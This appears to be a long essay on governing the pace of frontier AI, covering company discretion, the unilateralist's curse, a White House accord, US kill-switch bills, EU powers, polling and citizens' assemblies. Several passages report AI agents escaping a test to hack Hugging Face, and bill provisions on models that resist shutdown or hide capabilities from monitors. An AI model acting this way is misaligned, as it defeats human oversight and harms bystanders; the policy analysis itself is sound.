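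The case for allowing a permanent transfer of power is that people already make irreversible decisions by ordinary votes. A parliament can flood a village to build a dam, and no later parliament can bring the village back. But later voters can still decide what to do about the dam. A permanent transfer of power would take away their means of correcting any mistake, including the transfer itself. Mill thought that freedom did not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, and these voters would be giving away their descendants' freedom as well as their own.

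A temporary transfer of power is easier to defend. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, traditionally for no more than six months. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and the Republic did not recover. People could give an AI similar temporary powers against another AI that was acting too fast for them to respond, provided the powers expired and people could enforce the expiry.

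Keeping a legal right to take power back from an AI might not be enough. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that people would gradually lose the ability to make difficult decisions if they stopped practising, and that nobody would notice while the AI was doing well. Officials might still write competent-sounding reviews of its plans long after they could no longer make such plans themselves. To keep the transfer reversible, a government would have to keep paying people to do work that AI did better. Bentham's Bulldog's condition against "lock-in" doesn't cover this, because it requires the AI to be willing to change its values, not to give power back.

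A transfer that nobody could undo therefore seems illegitimate, even if everyone voted for it. If the only alternative were extinction, making the transfer might still be right, as the engineer's sabotage was. But later generations would not owe the AI obedience just because their ancestors had been desperate.

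## How companies and governments decide today

As of December 2026, a company's executives decide whether to train or release a frontier model in the United States. They don't need permission, and no federal law sets a safety standard that the model has to meet. But the government can still stop them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes them as the company's most advanced models.

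Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. Developers could give agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order left the decision to the companies, but the government then used an export law to overrule one of them.

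The US government can also refuse to buy from an AI company, as it did in February when it banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. States can fine companies that break their reporting rules, the European Commission can take a model off the European market, and courts can make a company pay for harm it causes. Hardly any of these powers apply before a training run begins.

### Zuckerberg's case for company discretion

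Zuckerberg thinks companies will be careful without anyone forcing them to coordinate. According to ABC News, he says they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He also says companies have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. He cites Meta's delay of its Muse agent as evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

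The delay is some evidence that a company will give up months of sales to make a consumer product trustworthy. It doesn't seem to have hurt Meta much, since *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Muse became one of the first popular AI personal assistants. But this is Zuckerberg's account of his own company. And because the delay was to a release, Meta's researchers could have kept using the model while customers waited.

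Customers mostly protect their own interests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, so Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a dissatisfied user. Some customers might even prefer an agent that harms other people, such as one that wins them a contract by reading a competitor's email.

Liability protects bystanders in principle, but a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability works much better for accidents the company can afford. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Zachary Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios, 2026). Suppose a company of that size plans a training run with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Preventing the disaster would be worth $50 billion to society but only $14 billion to the company, because it can't lose more than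 $1.4 trillion. If victims could prove their case only half the time, prevention would be worth just $7 billion to the company.

OpenAI has held back on other occasions besides halting its biggest training run over Astra's hacking ability. It delayed an open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it the following month. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI gave something up with these delays, but it chose how long they lasted. On the day Altman spoke, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

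Amodei also believes that market pressure can make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Yank-Jacobs argues that Meta is now capable enough to pull its competitors toward speed and scale instead. Amodei no longer thinks self-regulation is a complete solution, and his November principles would bind every frontier company by law.

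Under its safety framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release, which is a reason to doubt that each company sets its pace independently. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a release by the least careful company can start the process.

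### When one company's mistake is enough

Even if every lab is careful and wants the best for the world, the number of labs matters, because some actions take only one lab. If five labs refuse to publish a model that would help terrorists make a virus, their refusals achieve little once a sixth publishes it. The lab that acts will tend to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

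Imagine that a step really is dangerous, and that each of six labs independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one takes it is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

With 20 labs, the risk would be 88 percent. For six labs to bring it back down to 10 percent, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1.7 percent. A lab that considers itself 90 percent reliable may therefore be far less careful than the situation requires.

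The labs' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because labs use similar tests and hire people with similar training. If all six always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall to 10 percent. The table also includes an intermediate case with a 5 percent chance of a shared error that affects every lab, where separate mistakes account for the rest of each lab's 10 percent chance of error.

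| How the labs' errors are related | At least one lab is wrong | At least four of the six are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47% | 0.13% |
| Partly shared | 31% | 5% |
| Always the same | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that one lab acts alone, but they also make agreement between labs less reassuring. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should be more willing to defer to the group, for example by voting. If labs' errors are independent, requiring four labs to agree cuts the risk from 47 percent to about 0.13 percent. If the errors are partly shared, the risk under the same rule is still 5 percent. A vote among competitors on when to release their products might also break antitrust law.

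OpenAI's GPT-2 is a small real example of the unilateralist's curse. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of this language model because it was worried about misuse. A student in Germany built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to the company. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, so the Brown researchers may well have been right to publish. The curse makes it more likely that someone will act, which is bad only if the action is harmful.

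The same problem occurs in reverse when any one party can block an action. If six regulators could each veto a safe medical model, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, there would be a 47 percent chance that patients would lose it. Both companies and governments therefore need some way to combine their judgements, and giving each one the right to go ahead alone or the right to veto does not do that.

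### Who controls the companies

A few people may make a company's decisions. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. He says that every lab should set its own pace, which at Meta would mean that he sets it.

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. Fortune described the arrangement, which is set out in the company's filing to go public, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Because the co-founders hold this share through a separate holding company, they keep that control even after giving away the 80 percent of their equity that each has pledged. Their control ends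 if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to speed up, even if a slowdown costs them a lot of money. The trust could force it to slow down by electing directors willing to replace a chief executive who refused. But the arrangement also concentrates power, because three founders could hold a majority of the votes on most questions after the other four had left. The trust's power doesn't expire, but amendments to the company's rules could change it.

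Formal control can also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff. Employees could also use this power to restrain the company, if enough of them refused to train a model they thought was dangerous.

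Presidents can also put pressure on company leadership without any legal power to choose it. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies, though no law let the president dismiss him. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later and kept his job. Later that month, Intel agreed to give the US government a stake of about 10 percent.

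### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September puts the companies' discretion in writing. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

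The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
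4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The third layer adds the most, because it brings in people who don't work for the company. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. If one company's auditor gives a model an hour to break into a system and another company's auditor allows a week, nobody can use their reports to compare the two companies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually solve this.

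The accord is not legally enforceable. It says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. This is very close to Zuckerberg's position, and Yank-Jacobs, citing CNN, says that Zuckerberg wrote the document. The accord also says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time, so signatories could read it in different ways. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

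The White House has since put some pressure behind it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord provides no penalty for missing that date. A company that remembered June might still think it wise to comply, since the government controls exports and contracts and can make a voluntary request hard to refuse.

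### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress want to replace this improvised power with written rules. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down a system after a serious incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act before any harm occurs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

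| | Who decides | What triggers action | What the government can stop | Whether states may go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Running the model, users' access, or the whole system | Yes, except that state open-records laws can't reach companies' confidential reports |
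| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | A finding of imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Development, release or internal use | Not in three areas as introduced; yes in the November revision |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | A company's plan to release an advanced model | Release, until the regulator approves it | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of commerce and the department's AI testing centre, CAISI | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or an emergency | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Yes |

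The Kill Switch Act has the narrowest purpose. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to build, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Incidents that could lead to an emergency order include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or hiding what it can do from a monitoring system. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. Waiting for an incident would give officials real evidence, but it would leave the first victims unprotected.

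The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts incidents only if they occur outside structured testing, whereas this one began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It would be harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model, because the bill applies to companies that make their systems available to others.

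FRONTIER would have covered internal use. As introduced, it applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have begun to. That much training would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month. The secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days, then a final one for 90, and could renew it only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But an order requires an imminent risk. A model that makes its successor slightly harder to control might never meet that test, and the successor might not either.

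Of the four bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with a gradual increase in risk. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing models, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would strengthen one of the two incentives that Zuckerberg relies on. Its requirement for testing before internal use would cover models that developers never sell and that customers' preferences therefore don't influence.

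None of these proposals is law. The Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants a vote before the current Congress ends. FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan announced her revision in November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on the 29th that she had not released the full text. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, has not formally joined the new version. Schiff introduced MONITOR in the past week or so, and SAFE is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

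Any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

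### States and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have partly filled the gap with laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a model. The original FRONTIER Act was aimed mainly at these state laws, and would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

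The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But informal pressure can be enough to stop a bill. In February the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

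The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more formal power over finished models than any federal law in the United States. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers affect companies that want European customers, but give the Commission much less control over what a company trains and tests in California before offering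 it in Europe.

### Capture, slowness and abuse

One danger of giving a government more power over AI is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, because they care more about it than anyone else does. A rule that moved $10 billion from the American public to six companies would be worth about $1.7 billion to each company, so the companies would hire lobbyists to get it. It would cost each person about $30, so hardly anyone else would notice.

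AI companies are closely involved in drafting legislation. In October Anthropic was circulating a bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model independently. This limit would protect any developer from an arbitrary order, and it would especially suit a company that had lost its best models for nearly three weeks. The draft is much weaker than what Amodei asked for six weeks later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

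OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules, which argues that the main choices should be made democratically and that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise needed to inform them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that there are no agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control, and that the blueprint would have CAISI develop them with the companies being measured. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its provisions depend on the term. The companies know more about their models than anyone else, so CAISI could hardly write good tests without them. But it could ask outside researchers to write some of the tests and keep those secret from the companies.

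FRONTIER and MONITOR have a related weakness, because they rely on private auditors. Under FRONTIER as introduced, the largest developers would each hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. The auditor would be judging its own client on one of the hardest questions in the dispute. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. FRONTIER would require a yearly report to Congress on the auditors' independence, but having the Commerce Department assign the auditors might work better. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, wouldn't depend on the company for fees, though some might hope to work there later.

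The risk that AI companies will capture their regulator is a weak argument for leaving the decision with them. A captured agency mostly lets companies do what they would have done without it. It does additional harm to competitors whom the rules keep out, and to people who become less careful because they think someone is checking.

Slowness is a more serious objection to some of these bills than to others. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. That is after the period, March to September 2027, when Amodei worried that agents might take over the internet. But the secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, and an emergency order needs less preparation than a set of safety standards. Congress may be slower than any agency. The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July,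 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A law can also decide who bears the consequences when officials miss a deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA review new models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company's appeal fails and the shutdown continues if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. Gottheimer's rule would suit routine reviews of models that are probably safe, while the Kill Switch Act's rule would suit a model that has already caused harm.

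Abuse by those in office is the most troubling of the three objections, because the executive branch already has ways to act quickly. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the new power. The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but sets no expiry date. Even without a shutdown, the secretary could order a company after an incident to suspend accounts that the secretary considered at risk of breaking the law, or merely the company's terms of service. An official could use this against a journalist or political opponent who relies on AI for work. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider and could go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the suspended user no appeal.

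FRONTIER's expiry dates, written findings and expedited hearings would make this kind of abuse harder. They would probably reduce safety only slightly, because the government could still act within hours and explain why afterwards. FRONTIER would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. But an administration could still use other powers, such as export control, by giving a different reason, so the law would have to limit those powers too to prevent another suspension like June's.

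Officials can also misuse a power by not using it. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", and both the Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER would allow a secretary to act but not require it. Under FRONTIER, an auditor who found an imminent risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, but the secretary could then do nothing and the company could carry on.

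## What the public wants and how it could decide

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more slowly, but executives and officials can set its pace without asking the public. It is less clear what Americans would give up for slower development, or how their wishes could become a decision binding on companies and governments.

### Two polls from September 2026

Two large US polls came soon after Amodei's September call for a slowdown. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, and 55 percent wanted US companies to slow down or stop AI research and development. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI's development in the United States. Sixty-four percent called it too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans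 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI, according to polls reported in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast but still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because of competition with China.

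The parties were much closer in the spring. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the figures in its poll for The Economist were 82 and 59 percent, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. The October figures cover only registered voters, which may account for a little of the change. Voters also often adopt the views of their party's leaders, and in September Trump rejected a slowdown and Democrats began attacking him for it. Politicians may therefore have shaped public opinion as well as responded to it.

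Neither party has won much trust on AI. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle it, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Many people who want AI to slow down also want what fast development might bring. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Since 55 percent want companies to slow down or stop, at least about 5 percent of adults must want both a slowdown and faster development than China. The real overlap is probably much larger.

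People can want the United States to slow AI development and stay ahead of China without contradicting themselves. It could slow down a little and stay ahead if its lead were big enough, or if China slowed down too. Doctors could keep finding new uses for existing models in the meantime. But if Chinese companies caught up while American ones waited, voters would have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, and neither poll included that question.

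An earlier poll came closer to making voters choose between caution and staying ahead. In December 2025, Fox News reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This doesn't show that the majority would accept the United States falling behind, because voters could have chosen caution while assuming that it would stay ahead anyway.

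### How the question changes the answer

A week after the CBS poll, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults a similar question and got a very different result.

| What US AI companies should do | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

CBS asked about AI research and development in general and gave no end date, so respondents could have taken "stop" to mean a permanent ban on all AI work, including medical AI. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it. The wording probably explains much of the difference, but the two pollsters also recruit respondents differently. To measure the effect of the wording alone, a pollster would have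 to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

The condition for ending a pause also matters. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Such a pause might never end, whereas one that required only a safety evaluation might last a few months. Nearly three-quarters of the same adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both a pause and continued slow progress. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose the questions, but this inconsistency would make the headline figures hard to interpret whoever ran the survey.

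Some respondents may be picturing something else. Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours host, says that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT. A person who relies on a chatbot at work might oppose that but accept a limit on training its successor.

Pollsters can also change a result by letting people say they don't know. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent said about right, 2 percent said too slowly and 16 percent were not sure. The AP-NORC figures are almost the same for "too fast" but higher for the other two answers. The comparison is only suggestive because the polls were seven months apart, but unsure people who have to pick an answer may tend to avoid "too fast."

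The options a poll offers also affect who people say should be in charge. Voters in the Fox poll split between the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), with 11 percent choosing the president. The Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above technology companies. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, notes that nearly 8 in 10 Americans consider regulation urgent but agree much less on whom to trust with it. Rose works for IBM, which sells AI, but the polls support Rose's point.

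People in other countries are generally less worried about AI than Americans. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. The concerned share was 50 percent in the United States and only 16 percent in South Korea. A median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI, and 27 percent trusted China. These two countries have the most control over the pace of AI. The survey took place in early 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face, and concern may have risen since.

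### What the respondents never had to weigh

When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how much they knew about AI, 14 percent said a great deal, and 53 percent said just some or hardly anything. People don't need to understand how a model works to have a reasonable view about who should bear its risks. But the pollsters didn't tell them how many months a slowdown might delay a cancer treatment, or how much it might lower the risk of a disaster, and nobody knows which policy people would choose if they had that information.

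The 2025 statement against superintelligence made "strong public buy-in" one of its conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition. Ordinary polls are a poor way to check for it, because support could be above 50 percent with one wording and below it with another. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says polling gives only a broad indication of how people might judge different proposals.

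Some pollsters brief people before asking for their views, which gives whoever writes the briefing some influence over the answers. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), for example, used a questionnaire that cites research on AI's effects on economic growth and lists cases where AI programs broke regulations without being told to, gave false information or treated some groups unfairly. These problems are real, but someone who has just read about them may be readier to support regulation than someone who has just read about new antibiotics.

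### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang, who see the race as a stag hunt, want ordinary people to set its pace through a global citizens' assembly. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot, much as courts choose jurors. The members hear from experts, discuss the question for days or months, and make recommendations. Landemore and Tang want the global assembly to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

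An earlier version of their plan, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), explains more about how it would work. It proposed a randomly selected global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, with local assemblies to turn these into policies for each country. The United Nations would commission the process, and leaders in AI, leaders in participatory democracy and former members of other assemblies would help design and run it.

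An assembly could be drawn by lottery from the whole world. In 2021 the organisers of a world assembly on climate picked 100 places by lottery, giving densely populated areas a higher chance, and local groups then recruited candidates near each one. If a 100-member AI assembly matched the world's population, it would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. That is fair by the principle that everyone affected should have a say, but the US government would be hard to persuade.

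A hundred people may also be too few to decide a close question reliably. Suppose 45 percent of the world's people would favour a slowdown after hearing the arguments. A random group of 100 would have a majority in favour about 13 percent of the time. A random group of 1,000 would have one less than once in a thousand draws.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a faster plan in August 2026, because a full worldwide process might take years. It has three stages:

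1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models summarise the answers into a draft within months, keeping regional disagreements visible.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the earlier drafts.

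The first stage is quick because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach close to a billion people. Landemore points out that Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week in 2025. But a farmer in Malawi who doesn't use a chatbot would be left out, and companies would be running a consultation about their own regulation. Landemore, who once advised OpenAI on a similar programme, admits that the result would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. This could distort the summary without anyone intending it.

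No court could enforce the final document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments break but campaigners and other governments have used for decades to put pressure on them. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That might work on a small country, but the United States designs most of the leading chips, so it would have less to lose. A norm that takes decades to gain influence would also come too late for a decision about next year's training runs.

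### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers have already tried smaller versions. In a Deliberative Poll, a method from Stanford University, a sample of the public answers a set of questions, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same questions again. A control group answers both times without deliberating. If support for a rule rose from 55 to 65 percent among participants and from 55 to 60 percent in the control group, deliberation would account for 5 of the 10 points.

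The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of this kind from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States, another 52 from Colorado, and control groups. The participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the national group and 14 for Colorado, so the poll could detect only fairly large changes in opinion. The law doesn't cover generative AI, so the participants' views on it are weak evidence of how fast they think frontier models should develop.

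The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2026 forum on AI agents addresses the dispute more directly, but companies including Microsoft and DoorDash joined it, according to the lab. Their involvement makes it more likely that someone will act on the results, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer questions about how agents should behave over questions about whether to build more capable ones.

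People who deliberate about AI can become more optimistic about it. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, notes that earlier research found this effect and examines how it varied between groups in a poll covering Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford ran that poll with Meta, which benefits when people feel better about AI. Even so, the finding gives supporters of restraint reason not to assume that a better-informed public would agree with them. But greater optimism doesn't show that an assembly would vote to speed up AI development, since many Americans in the CBS poll expected medical breakthroughs and still wanted slower development.

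Different participants might have changed their minds in a different direction. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a benchmark that compares chatbots' influence on people with the changes in deliberative polls, and acknowledges that it must assume another random group would have responded in much the same way. Organisers of a public assembly on AI could test that assumption by running several assemblies at once. If five separate groups reached the same conclusion about the pace of AI development, governments would have much more reason to take it seriously than if one did.

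### Himmelreich's objections and some others

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs this kind of participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the case for it is weak because most decisions about AI don't require public authorisation. He also thinks it duplicates the work of legislatures, courts and regulators, which already make rules for companies, and he would rather make those bodies more democratic than build new ones. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and that a process focused on AI may overlook larger moral problems. He also doesn't think more participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

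Himmelreich's first point is convincing for a photo-editing app but much weaker for a training run that could endanger people who never bought the product. Even Nozick, a defender of private property, thought someone had to authorise risks like that. The point about duplication is harder to answer, because Congress could set and enforce a limit on AI, while an assembly could only recommend one. The best reply is that Congress hasn't done so, and that no existing institution represents the people of every country at risk. Himmelreich could still say that the money for a global assembly would do more good if spent on a regulator with enough staff.

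The experts who brief an assembly's members could also capture it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of citizens' assemblies, claims that random selection shields them from capture. Random selection stops companies from choosing the members, but the members still have to learn about AI from someone. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a US council of 100 randomly selected people who would spend three months learning from material prepared by experts in government and industry. Many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies, so the council might never hear a good case for stopping.

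Some evidence suggests that members don't just absorb what they hear. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that how opinions change after deliberation seems to depend on people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. This selectivity helps only if members hear good arguments from both sides. Organisers could let critics and companies each choose some of the speakers, or give two groups different briefings and see whether their conclusions differ.

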